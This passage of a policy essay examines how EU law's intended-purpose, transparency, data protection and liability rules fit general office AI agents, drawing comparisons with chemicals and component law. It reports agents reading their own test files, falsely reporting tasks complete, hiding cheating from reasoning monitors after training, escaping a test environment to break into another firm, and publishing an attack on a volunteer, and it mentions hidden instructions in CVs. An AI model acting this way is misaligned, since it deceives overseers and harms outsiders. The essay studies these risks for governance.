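A condition can also apply to a combination of activities. In February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb that engineers call the "rule of 2". It says that an agent without human oversight should not do all three of the following at once: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take action affecting individuals. The office agent does all three if it reads CVs from strangers, which can contain hidden instructions as well as personal data, and then sends interview invitations. The firm could follow the rule by having an employee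 check and send the invitations.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a condition on reversibility would interrupt an agent's work. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents running on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A firm that required approval only for those would get about one request per 125 actions. However, almost half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that writes to suppliers all day would probably need approval far more often.

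Conditions can also be too crude. Nannini and colleagues criticise a rule that requires approval for every financial action, because it delays small routine payments and provides too little scrutiny of large payments that might raise sanctions problems. They expect that deployers will need separate settings for different types of decision.

The condition on supervision is the most likely to lapse. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and recommends that lawmakers not require approval for every action.

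Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer approvals, but the recommendation is reasonable for programming, where the user can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, as it does when ranking job applicants. A firm that reads every file behind the agent's ranking at first may well stop by the tenth vacancy, whatever the provider's conditions require.

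Operating conditions have the same gap as the inventory. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but it is much harder to detect when an agent is evaluating a person. Suppose the employee saves the 60 CVs in a folder that the firm has released to the agent. The agent spends nothing, overwrites nothing and returns a list for the employee to read, so it meets all four conditions. The ranking also counts as reversible because anyone can delete the spreadsheet, but deleting it will not help an applicant who has already missed out on the job. The firm could have prevented the ranking only by keeping CVs out of the agent's reach.

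### Previews, approvals and warnings

Once an employee has assigned a job, the agent can provide information about that job. Before starting on Thursday, the agent could display its plan to read 60 CVs, look up former employers, rank the applicants and save the list. The employee, or a manager who receives a copy, can then object.

A preview can become outdated because agents change their plans. In the earlier example of an agent that fills a vacancy on its own, the agent began ranking applicants only after 60 people had applied for eight interview slots, so a preview from the first day would not have included that step. The provider would have to make the agent show a new plan whenever it adds a different kind of step, such as evaluating people.

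Agents also inform users by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code to see why the agent had stopped. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Users can learn something even from a question about approach. An employee who has to choose between ranking by experience and ranking by qualifications at least knows that the agent will produce a ranking. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

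Too many requests would lead the firm to switch them off. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the answer. While a manager considers the email to a supplier, the agent can continue with the other invoices.

A provider could also have the agent warn users when a task falls outside the range it has been tested on, much as an automated vehicle prompts the driver to take over when it is about to leave its operating conditions. The provider would need only a list of its tests, which it already has, rather than a list of every use. On Thursday the employee might read "The provider has not tested this agent on evaluating people," which would be more useful to them than most of a system card.

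To display this warning, the software has to recognise the task it is being used for. It could do that easily if given CVs, but less easily if given a table of anonymous scores. A warning based on the agent's own confidence would be less reliable, because Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have become little better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

### Logs and written reasoning

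Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. For other high-risk systems, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". That reference to purpose causes less trouble for logging than for accuracy, because the provider can record every tool call without knowing what the task is.

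*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks show what an agent achieved, but only logs show how and why. For example, a pass mark alone would not have shown that the agents read their own test files. Logs may also help a firm notice unusual runs. *AgentSpy* generally rated repeated runs of one task as more alike than sets that included a run of another task. Similar software might flag Thursday's job as different from the usual invoices, though only after the agent had done it.

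Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 12 as requiring a log that shows not only what the agent did but also why it chose one tool over another, why it abandoned a plan, and which information from step 3 influenced step 7. They find that no current agent framework records enough to meet this standard. They also cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. A provider therefore has to record, independently of the agent's report, what happened to the files and the mailbox. But a log that copies every CV creates a second store of applicants' personal data, which data protection law discourages.

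A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. Google reported in October 2026 that a model's reasoning can omit shortcuts it took. Training can cause such omissions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

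A deployer usually cannot know whether the model in its agent went through similar training. The deployer can use the written reasoning as a clue to why the agent ranked someone last, but should rely on the recorded actions for what the agent did.

### What customers turn out to use agents for

A provider that cannot list an agent's uses in advance can count them afterwards. Several developers have published such counts, mostly by having software classify sessions so that no researcher reads them. Anthropic has published one study of tool calls and another of Claude Code. Its *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers the product most like the office agent, and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work nobody wants* gives further details. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines Codex, which OpenAI first designed for programming.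 *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is based on a survey of practitioners.

| What the researchers studied | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by agents on Anthropic's models | 998,481 calls | Nearly 50% in software engineering, and no more than a few percent in any other field |
| Claude Cowork | 1.2 million sessions from over 600,000 organisations, 11–31 May 2026 | 33.4% business process and operations, the largest of 20 categories; little software development |
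| Claude Code | About 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | Estimated value of the typical task up by about 25% |
| Codex, types of task | 4% of outside users, 28 days to 11 June 2026 | Software work the largest share in every group of users |
| Codex, length of task | 0.1% of individual users who had agreed to the use of their data for training | Users with at least one request worth eight hours of human work: 2.1% in December 2025, 25.6% in May 2026 |
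| Deployed agents, by survey | 69 agents | 26 fields of application; 92.5% serve people rather than other software |

The results differ so much between products that a firm can learn little about its own product from another product's figures. Software engineering dominates Anthropic's tool calls but makes up only a small part of Cowork's use. The mix also changes over time. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

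The Cowork figures are the most informative for the firm with the office agent. The largest category, at 33.4%, includes reconciling spreadsheets, so Monday's job is common and a sensible provider will have tested it. But the category also includes onboarding checklists, and Anthropic expects people in finance, human resources and administration to use it. The firm therefore cannot tell from the 33.4% how many customers use the agent to make decisions about people.

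Broad categories are a general weakness of this method. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their survey of American workers with measures based on chat logs and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. A provider could partly avoid this by sorting sessions by the sensitive uses in Annex III and publishing each use's share of the total.

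Even then, the count could miss some of the uses that matter most. Johnston and colleagues classified each Codex request by the outcome the user asked for, ignoring what the agent did along the way. If a user asked an agent to fill a vacancy and it ranked the applicants on its own initiative, this method would not count the ranking. To protect privacy, Anthropic also leaves out clusters of activity with too few calls or customers. Rare uses can still affect many people. If 0.1% of the 1.2 million Cowork sessions had each ranked 60 applicants, they would have covered 72,000 applications in three weeks.

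Not every provider can produce usage figures. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate calls of a customer's agent into a session, so it sees single actions without the task they belong to. The company that sells the finished agent is better placed to collect these figures, but it may prefer not to. If it publishes the share of customers who use the agent to screen applicants, it can no longer claim that this use was unforeseeable, and it will have to explain what it did to enforce its exclusion of that use.

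### Who must be told when an agent emails a stranger?

The firm can learn from inventories, operating conditions, warnings and usage figures, but the supplier who receives Monday's email sees none of them. Article 50(1) addresses the supplier's position by requiring providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty depends on contact with a person and very little on the subject of the conversation, so it suits an agent with no fixed use much better than Article 13 does.

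The word "intended" could still have caused difficulty, because the provider of a general agent may not know whether the agent will ever write to anyone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), a provider that cannot reliably determine beforehand whether its agent will interact with people should design and instruct it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The provider therefore doesn't have to predict what the agent will be used for.

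The European Commission also wants agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The supplier should therefore learn both that an AI wrote the email and which firm it represents. Article 50(1) mentions only the first. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court might not require the second, but an email about an unpaid invoice would make little sense if it didn't name the firm.

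The table applies the guidelines to the office agent. The cases are invented, and the answers cover only Article 50(1).

| What happens | Is a notice required? |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to the supplier's clerk and sends the email itself | Yes |
| The agent drafts the email, and an employee reviews it properly and sends it | No, because the clerk is corresponding with the employee |
| An employee approves 40 emails at once without reading them | Probably, because the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty |
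| The agent writes to a company's general address | Yes, if a person is reasonably likely to deal with the message |
| The agent exchanges order data with the supplier's software, and neither firm intends the data for a person | No |
| The clerk forwards the agent's email to a colleague | Probably no new notice, because a person has passed it on |
| The agent ranks applicants and writes to none of them | No |

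The Commission's example of how to disclose AI use in an email is a label at the top. A sentence in the firm's terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a hidden watermark that only software can read. Signing the email "your office assistant" would also not be enough, because the Commission considers "assistant" ambiguous.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Reminders may be needed in riskier settings, such as complaints or financial advice. The agent must identify itself if the clerk asks or seems confused.

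A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. Most people know that AI agents exist but may not recognise one that emails them. The exception can cover an internal assistant for trained staff, so a finance team that uses an agent may not need a notice, but a supplier the agent emails does.

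Article 50(1) requires the provider to build the notice into the agent. The firm has no such duty unless it developed the agent or had it developed. The notice also has to be credible. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which attackers faked identities in dealings with agents, and anyone can type "AI agent acting for" above a fraudulent payment request. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with verifiable digital credentials, but requires this only as far as feasible.

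Nannini and colleagues, writing before the guidelines appeared, extended transparency to everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. The Commission interprets Article 50(1) more narrowly, as applying only when the AI interacts directly with a person. If the agent ranks the 60 applicants and emails interview invitations to the top eight, those eight must be told that an AI wrote to them, but need not be told that it ranked them. The other 52 get no notice under this provision because the agent never contacted them. From December 2027, Article 26 would require the firm to tell all 60 that it was using the system on them, but only if the agent is high-risk.

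## How do other laws treat products with many uses?

A solvent maker has much the same difficulty as the provider of the office agent. Its customers may thin paint with the solvent, clean metal or dissolve glue, and each use endangers people in a different way. EU law still requires the company to tell customers how to use the solvent safely, so a duty to inform does not always need a product with one fixed use. American courts have decided what the supplier of a many-use material owes the people its customers injure. Data protection and product liability law also have to deal with tools with many uses.

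### Chemicals: a customer can report a new use

REACH (2006), the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires the supplier of a hazardous substance to provide a safety data sheet. If a company registers such a substance at ten tonnes or more a year, the sheet comes with *exposure scenarios*, which describe the conditions for using it safely. *Identified uses* are those that the supplier intends or that its customers have reported to it. The supplier also has to list any uses it advises against.

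Suppose a workshop buys five tonnes of toluene a year to clean metal parts by hand. Toluene is a solvent whose vapour can harm the nervous system. The supplier's exposure scenarios cover industrial painting but not cleaning.

1. **The workshop compares its use with the scenarios.** It finds that none of them fits. It could change its process to match one, or switch to a safer solvent.
2. **It reports the use to the supplier.** reachonline.eu's *Article 37*, an online text of the provision, gives every customer the right to do this in writing so that the use becomes an identified one. A brief general description is the minimum. The workshop also has to supply enough detail for an exposure scenario, such as how long employees clean each day and how good the ventilation is.
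3. **The supplier responds.** It can assess the use and add it to the data sheet. If it cannot support the use because of risks to health or the environment, it must promptly give its reasons to the workshop and to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the use becomes one it advises against. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, understands the rules to let a supplier refuse for commercial reasons too, but says that it must then stop selling for that use.
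4. **If the supplier does not cover the use, the workshop can assess it.** Under REACH it may do so even for a use the supplier advises against.

ECHA's *About a Downstream User Chemical Safety Report (DU CSR)* sets out the steps of that assessment. The workshop gathers information on the use, estimates how much toluene its employees are exposed to, checks that the estimate is below the limit value, and documents the result. Suppose it estimates 250 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The limit is 192, the EU's indicative value for toluene in workplace air over an eight-hour day. The ratio of exposure to limit is 250/192, or 1.3, so the use is unsafe. If an extractor removes 60% of the vapour, exposure falls to 100 and the ratio to 0.52. The workshop can then go ahead with the extractor running, if skin contact and releases to the environment also pass.

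According to *Downstream Users*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, the workshop has six months from receiving the data sheet to tell ECHA that it is preparing a report and twelve months to finish the report, which it does not have to submit. A customer that uses less than one tonne a year can skip the assessment but must tell ECHA that it is relying on the exemption. A customer may also do its own assessment to keep its process secret from the supplier.

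REACH can handle many uses because it separates the supplier's knowledge of the hazard from the customer's knowledge of the exposure. The hazard is what toluene does to the body at a given dose, which is the same whether people paint or clean with it. The annex on customers' assessments, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, requires the workshop to take account of the supplier's information, so the workshop doesn't have to repeat the toxicology. Customers must also report new information on hazards and protective measures back up the supply chain, a duty that has its own chapter in ECHA's guidance.

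The same division would suit agents fairly well, since the provider can test an agent's general behavior and the firm knows what job it is giving the agent.

REACH also treats the customer more leniently than the AI Act does. Under REACH, the workshop that assesses its own use remains a customer with one extra duty, while under the AI Act, the employer that ranks applicants in breach of the agent's terms takes on all of a provider's duties. The supplier of toluene has to explain a refusal on health grounds, whereas the agent's provider only has to have clearly forbidden the use to avoid the amended duty to help.

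Parts of the scheme would not work for agents. The workshop's manager can describe the new use of toluene in a letter because a person chose that use and it will be much the same next month. An agent might start ranking applicants halfway through filling a vacancy, without being told to, which would leave no time to write to the provider. Even for tasks that employees choose, a procedure with deadlines of six and twelve months makes sense only if the task recurs. A firm could reasonably report that it intends to rank applicants with an agent, but not every request its employees type.

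The assessment also depends on a limit value. Toxicologists can determine a safe limit for toluene in the air, but no comparable limit exists for how far a ranking may disadvantage older applicants. Nor can a firm estimate that disadvantage from physical facts such as the size of a room, as it can with exposure to toluene. A supplier's data on toluene also remain valid for much longer than an agent provider's test results, because toluene's hazards don't change, whereas a software update can change how an agent behaves.

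### Components: Teflon in jaw implants

In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, invented a spongy implant material called Proplast. He founded a company, Vitek, which used it to make implants for damaged jaw joints. Vitek made Proplast partly from DuPont's Teflon resin and covered one side of each implant with Teflon film to protect it from wear. The film broke into particles, and patients suffered pain as the implants wore away the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, and many patients sued DuPont.

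The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for DuPont in about 280 of these actions in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996). The patients argued that the film was defectively designed for a foreseeable use and that DuPont should have warned them or their doctors. The court rejected both claims under the *component-parts doctrine*. Under this doctrine, the supplier of a safe material or part with many uses is not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product, and has no duty to warn that product's users.

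The judges asked why the part had failed. DuPont could have been liable if the film itself had been flawed. But it was ordinary film that manufacturers also used in pipe insulation and solar collectors, and Vitek had chosen it for an unsuitable purpose. The Eighth Circuit considered foreseeability irrelevant. It adopted another court's reasoning that a supplier would otherwise have to "retain an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business". It also thought this burden disproportionate, since an implant that sold for at least $50 contained a few cents' worth of Teflon.

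In 1967, however, DuPont had written to Homsy's hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the long-term studies such use required. It pointed to published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly in load-bearing joints, and it made the hospital sign a disclaimer. Homsy replied that DuPont's references were "crucially incomplete" and that later research had solved the problem. DuPont repeated its position to Vitek in 1977. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the implants in 1983 and ordered them off the market in 1991, about a year after DuPont stopped supplying Vitek.

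The lower court had relied on this history for a second ground, the *bulk-supplier* or *sophisticated-purchaser doctrine*. Under this doctrine, a supplier may have a duty to warn, but fulfills it by making sure that an expert buyer understands the risks. The appeals court did not need to decide this point because the component-parts doctrine had settled the case.

Under exceptions to the component-parts doctrine, a supplier can be liable if it designed the part specially for the use in question or had some control over the design of the finished product. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), a case about an industrial press, the Tennessee Supreme Court answered a question from federal judges by recognising the doctrine in that state. But it kept suppliers liable if they substantially take part in integrating a component into the design of a product and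 the integration makes the product defective.

Judge Heaney dissented in the Teflon case. He agreed that a supplier should not have to research every possible application. But there was evidence that DuPont knew what Vitek was making and knew that Teflon could disintegrate in a load-bearing joint whatever the design. Holding DuPont responsible for what it knew would not have required it to do more research. He would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell the film or given Vitek better warnings.

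Heaney's argument is strong on fairness, because the majority's rule can leave injured people with nobody to sue. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, a law firm's defence of the rule, acknowledges that courts applied it even when the finished product's manufacturer was insolvent. But wider liability also has drawbacks. A 1998 bill in the U.S. Congress linked lawsuits over implant materials to a shortage of those materials. Congress passed it that year to give suppliers a quick way out of unwarranted suits, which a supplier earning a few cents per implant could hardly afford to fight.

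The developer of a general-purpose model can make a good case that it resembles DuPont, because it sells one model to thousands of companies and cannot study every product they build with it. The AI Act similarly requires the model's developer to inform the companies that integrate the model, and leaves responsibility for the finished system to its provider.

The provider of the office agent is in a weaker position, because it sells a finished product. Unlike Vitek, which moulded Teflon resin into a new product, the firm that buys the agent doesn't make it into something else. A company that develops both the model and the agent plainly controls the finished product's design. A company that trains its model specially to operate office software comes close to the exception for parts made for a particular use.

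There are further differences even for a company that supplies only the model:

- **It often runs the product.** DuPont shipped film and had no part in the operations. A developer that hosts its model processes every request the agent sends, and can refuse one or change the model overnight.
- **It can change the material.** Courts in the Teflon cases reasoned that Teflon with a different design would no longer be Teflon. A developer can train a model to decline to rank job applicants and still have a model that reconciles invoices.
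- **It may know more about the uses.** Some developers already count what customers do with their agents. Heaney's objection about actual knowledge would apply to a developer whose own figures showed that thousands of firms were screening applicants.

The bulk-supplier doctrine also fits office agents badly because it assumes there is an expert between the supplier and the people at risk. Homsy had read the studies, disputed them and run trials on animals and humans. The employee with 60 CVs has probably never seen a test of the agent, so a warning to that employee's firm protects the applicants much less than DuPont's letter could have protected the patients.

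In its letter, DuPont also told the hospital how Teflon was likely to fail in the use DuPont refused to support. The AI Act may not require a provider that has clearly excluded recruitment to explain how its system is likely to fail in that use.

### Data protection: the purpose belongs to the processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose every time it processes personal data. The organisation may not reuse the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

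The French data protection authority (CNIL) rejects developers' objection that they cannot state a purpose for training a model that may turn out to have unexpected abilities. Its *AI system development* (2026) says the requirement to state a purpose has to be adapted to AI but still applies. A developer that knows how customers will use its system should state that use. The developer of a general-purpose system can instead describe the type of system and what it is technically capable of, but must include both. CNIL expects the developer to list the capabilities, and considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too broad a purpose.

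This CNIL guidance covers the training of systems, not their use at work, and is meant to limit which personal data developers collect. But the formula could also help describe an agent. The table applies it to the office agent, with invented entries.

| Element | Status in CNIL's guidance | What the agent's provider could write |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Needed | An agent built on a large language model, for work with email, office files and websites |
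| Feasible functions and capabilities | Needed | Finds, compares, summarises and ranks documents, including documents about people; writes and sends messages; fills in web forms |
| Foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk | Good practice | Evaluating people from CVs or performance reviews; contacting outsiders |
| Functions excluded by design | Good practice | Cannot make payments or analyse faces |
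| Conditions of use | Good practice | Sold to businesses by subscription, mainly for administration |

The second and third rows include ranking people, which the inventory of the agent's tools did not. A list of capabilities therefore provides information that a list of tools leaves out, and the provider can write it without knowing how any customer will use the agent.

However, the list does not show how well the agent ranks people. Providers may also be reluctant to publish it, because a company that names "evaluating people from CVs" as a foreseeable capability would have to exclude that use just as clearly to stay out of the high-risk category. The two statements are compatible, just as a ladder can hold more people than its label allows.

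In 2026 several public bodies considered how the rule on purposes applies to agents in use, and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gave the most practical answer. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes an agent as a means of processing data and adds that using one "is not a purpose in itself". One agent can serve several kinds of processing, and each needs its own purpose and justification. In the authority's example, an organisation replaces the employee who books its business travel with an agent that consults the same services. The organisation needs no new legal basis because the processing stays the same, but it would need one for any further processing the agent does.

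The firm in our example is therefore doing two kinds of processing with the same tool when it uses the agent for invoices on Monday and job applicants on Thursday. If the firm has always ranked applicants by hand, it already has a purpose for reading their CVs. But if the agent also searches the web for their former employers, the firm has to justify that search separately.

AEPD applies the same separation to the agent's memory. A firm can let the agent draw freely on one large store, or divide the memory by type of processing, by case and by user. The authority wants firms to separate it at least by type of processing. That would keep the sick note in the earlier example out of the ranking of internal candidates.

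CIANum, the French advisory council on AI, reached similar conclusions in July. Its *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) finds that agents strain the rule on purposes because their makers design them for many tasks in many fields. The council wants agents to use data only for the tasks people give them, and it suggests a separate session for each kind of processing. For every task, the user should be able to see which personal data the agent used, which other agents and outside services took part, and in what order. This record would depend on the task the agent carried out, so nobody would have to predict the task in advance.

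In a January report, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warned that organisations using agents may define purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. It thinks systems with no clear purposes, or with connections to databases they don't need, increase the risk of harm. These are early thoughts, and the ICO says in *Next steps* that the report should not be treated as guidance or as a statement of what it expects.

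Data protection law avoids the AI Act's main difficulty because the organisation that carries out a particular activity must state the purpose of that activity. The employer knows that it is filling a vacancy, even if the provider sold the agent for "everyday office work". The law also applies to the ranking whether or not the agent is high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR can help the applicants too. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If the agent ranks 60 people and invites eight without anyone checking, it has probably made such a decision about the other 52. The firm would need one of the Article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and would have to tell the applicants about the automated decision and the logic behind it. The firm would still have these duties if an employee approved the ranking only as a formality. In a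 2023 judgment on credit scores by the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. CIANum concludes from the judgment that human involvement must have a real influence on the outcome. A personnel department can rely on a ranking in the same way as a lender relies on a score.

But the GDPR's rule on purposes does little to keep an agent from ranking job applicants badly. Applicants send their CVs so that the firm can choose among them, and even a poor ranking serves that purpose. The GDPR's separate requirements of fairness and accuracy also apply, but the law makes the firm responsible without entitling it to the provider's test results, so the firm still has to find out how the agent performs.

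The rule also assumes that someone set the purpose before the processing began. When an agent decides on its own to evaluate people, a firm that chose the agent and gave it the task is still the controller, but it may learn what the agent did with the data only from the logs. Separate sessions and restricted folders help because they limit what the agent can reach, even when nobody foresaw its next step.

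### Product liability: judging the use that caused harm

National law and the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determine who pays when an AI system injures someone. The AI Act does not settle this, and the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, as CIANum recalls. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

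An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court considers all the circumstances, including:

- the product's presentation and characteristics, with its labels and instructions;
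- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- when the product left the manufacturer's control, if the manufacturer kept control after the sale.

The provider's statement of purpose is therefore only part of the evidence. According to the directive's recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. It also cannot contract out of its liability to the injured person. Banning a use in the terms of service may affect how much safety people can expect, but it does not take the agent outside the directive, whereas consistently excluding a use can take the agent outside Article 13.

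Courts can apply this test to a product with many uses without listing them all. By the time a case reaches court, a particular use has already caused an injury, and the court need only decide whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen that use. Suppose the office agent tidies a shared folder and deletes an employee's family photos, which had synchronised from a phone. No manual would have listed this as a use, but a court could still find that people who give an agent access to their files are entitled to expect it not to destroy unrelated ones.

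The list in Article 7 also suits agents better than the other laws examined here, because it includes learning, connected products and control after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing updates within its control. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers and changes it every few weeks will seldom be able to use this defence.

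The directive treats components much as the American doctrine does. The developer of a defective model can be liable together with the agent's manufacturer if the model made the agent defective. The developer is not liable if the defect lies in the agent's design or in the instructions the agent's manufacturer gave the developer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer.

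The directive also contains a transparency duty. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. An employee who lost the photos might therefore see test results that the firm never got when it bought the agent.

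That disclosure comes too late for the employee who has to decide on Thursday whether to ask for a ranking. The threat of liability may encourage the provider to publish better warnings, but only about the kinds of damage that the directive covers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data unless the data is used for work. Only natural persons can claim, so the firm cannot claim if the agent deletes its invoices. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. An applicant who misses an interview because the agent ranked them too low would have to turn to equality law or data protection law, even if the provider could easily have foreseen the ranking.

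## What can instructions for use honestly promise for an agent?

The provider of the office agent has reason to warn its customers even where Article 13 does not apply, because a missing warning can count against it in a liability case. It has no ready template, since Staufer and colleagues know of no documentation framework for agents comparable to model cards, apart from the agent cards in their own index. For each sentence it drafts, the provider can ask what might make that sentence false after the sale and whether it controls that cause.

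### What a provider can and cannot promise

The table applies this check to eleven statements that a customer might like to read.

| Statement | Can the provider promise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent and which version is running | Outright | The provider decides both, if nobody else can replace the model |
| Which tools the agent has | Outright | The provider connects them and can block others |
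| Which folders its file tool cannot open | Outright | Software outside the model enforces the limit |
| Which actions the log records | Outright | The provider built the log |
| Which tests the provider ran, with the results | Outright | These are past events |
| How often the agent succeeds at a task | Under stated conditions | Success depends on the version, the task and the material |
| How many mistakes supervision catches | Under stated conditions | It depends on who checks, and how |
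| How often the agent refuses a forbidden use | Under stated conditions | It depends on how the user words the request |
| That it suits any office task | Not now | Nobody has listed the tasks, so nobody has tested them all |
| That it never acts outside its assignment | Not now | No number of tests can rule this out |
| That its explanation of an action is complete | Not now | A model's written reasoning can omit what it did |

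Even the outright promises need care. A provider that licenses its model from another company can state the version truthfully only if that company is not allowed to replace the model without notice. A list of tools needs a date because the tools may change.

Instructions for use can safely state test results, such as that an agent matched 291 of 300 invoices to the right order in September, because nothing that happens later can change them. Predictions based on those results are less certain. If the 300 invoices were a random sample of customers' invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 1.4% to 5.6%, and this range applies only to invoices like those tested.

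The effect of supervision depends partly on the customer. Suppose the agent gets 3% of invoices wrong. An employee who opens every attachment might catch nine errors in ten, which leaves 0.3%, or about one invoice in 300. An employee who skims the list might catch two in ten, which leaves 2.4%, or about seven in 300. The provider can measure the 3%, but it can only describe the kind of checking that would reduce it to 0.3%. The effect of supervision also depends on the model. OpenAI's confirmation policy more than halved harmful outcomes for one model and made little difference to its successor.

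A provider cannot promise that its agent will stay on task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment that should have contained them and broke into another company's systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a smaller case from February, in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an agent's contribution and the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

Such cases may be rare, but "never" is a strong claim. Even if 3,000 tests without a stray action had put the rate below 0.1%, a firm that assigns 50 jobs a day, 250 days a year, could still see about a dozen stray actions a year.

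### A specimen for the office agent

The example below uses invented details and assumes that the provider has consistently excluded the uses in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk. Article 13 then does not bind the provider, but it is still a good standard to follow.

> **Office agent, version 4.2, 1 October 2026.** The provider is [name, address, contact for faults]. We have tested the agent on matching invoices to orders and booking meetings. You may use it for other office tasks, but we have not tested those, so you need to check every result before you rely on it. You may not use it to rank or assess people, or for the other uses on the attached list, though it might still do these if asked. Its email and file tools open only the mailboxes and folders you release, and cannot delete files. On websites where you are logged in, it can do whatever your account can, including placing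 orders. In September 2026 it matched 291 of 300 invoices to the right order and booked 192 of 200 meetings correctly. All documents were legible and in English or German; we expect more errors with poor scans. Our software holds every email from the email tool until an employee approves it, but does not hold messages sent through websites. Approval catches mistakes only if the employee reads the message and its attachments. The Stop button prevents new steps but does not recall emails or cancel orders. The agent may take steps you did not request, invent missing figures, or follow instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Under "Activity" you can view and export every action for six months. The agent's explanation of an action may be wrong. We give 14 days' notice before we change the model or tools, and publish new test results with each version.

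Without the entry on other office tasks, the page would describe a product for invoices and meetings rather than an agent with no fixed use.

### Three weak sentences and their corrections

A marketing department would probably have preferred the sentences on the left.

| Weak sentence | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| The agent is 97% accurate. | In September 2026 version 4.2 matched 291 of 300 legible invoices, in English or German, to the right order. |
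| You can stop the agent at any time. | The Stop button prevents new steps. It does not recall emails or cancel orders. |
| The agent carries out only the tasks you give it. | The agent may take steps you did not request. Its file tool cannot open folders you have not released. |

The 97% figure comes from the same test as the corrected version, so the arithmetic is right. But a personnel officer could think it applies to job applicants, and a bookkeeper could think it applies to faded receipts. The correction states the task, the material, the version and the date, and each of these details lets some readers see that the figure does not apply to their job. It also gives the number of tests, so readers can see that 97% is not exact.

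The button does stop the agent, as the sentence about stopping says, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 of the Act, which requires a way to halt a high-risk system, treats halting as straightforward. An agent that places orders may do things nobody can reverse, and it may have no "safe state" to return to. If someone stops the office agent halfway through a month's invoices, the spreadsheet will contain some new entries and some old ones. A longer manual should explain how to find out where the agent stopped.

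The weak sentence about tasks is a claim about what the agent will choose to do, which the provider cannot guarantee. In the correction, the provider acknowledges this and adds a limit that software enforces regardless of what the agent chooses. The firm can use that limit, for example by keeping CVs in a folder it has not released to the agent.

### Can the specimen be concise, complete, correct and clear at once?

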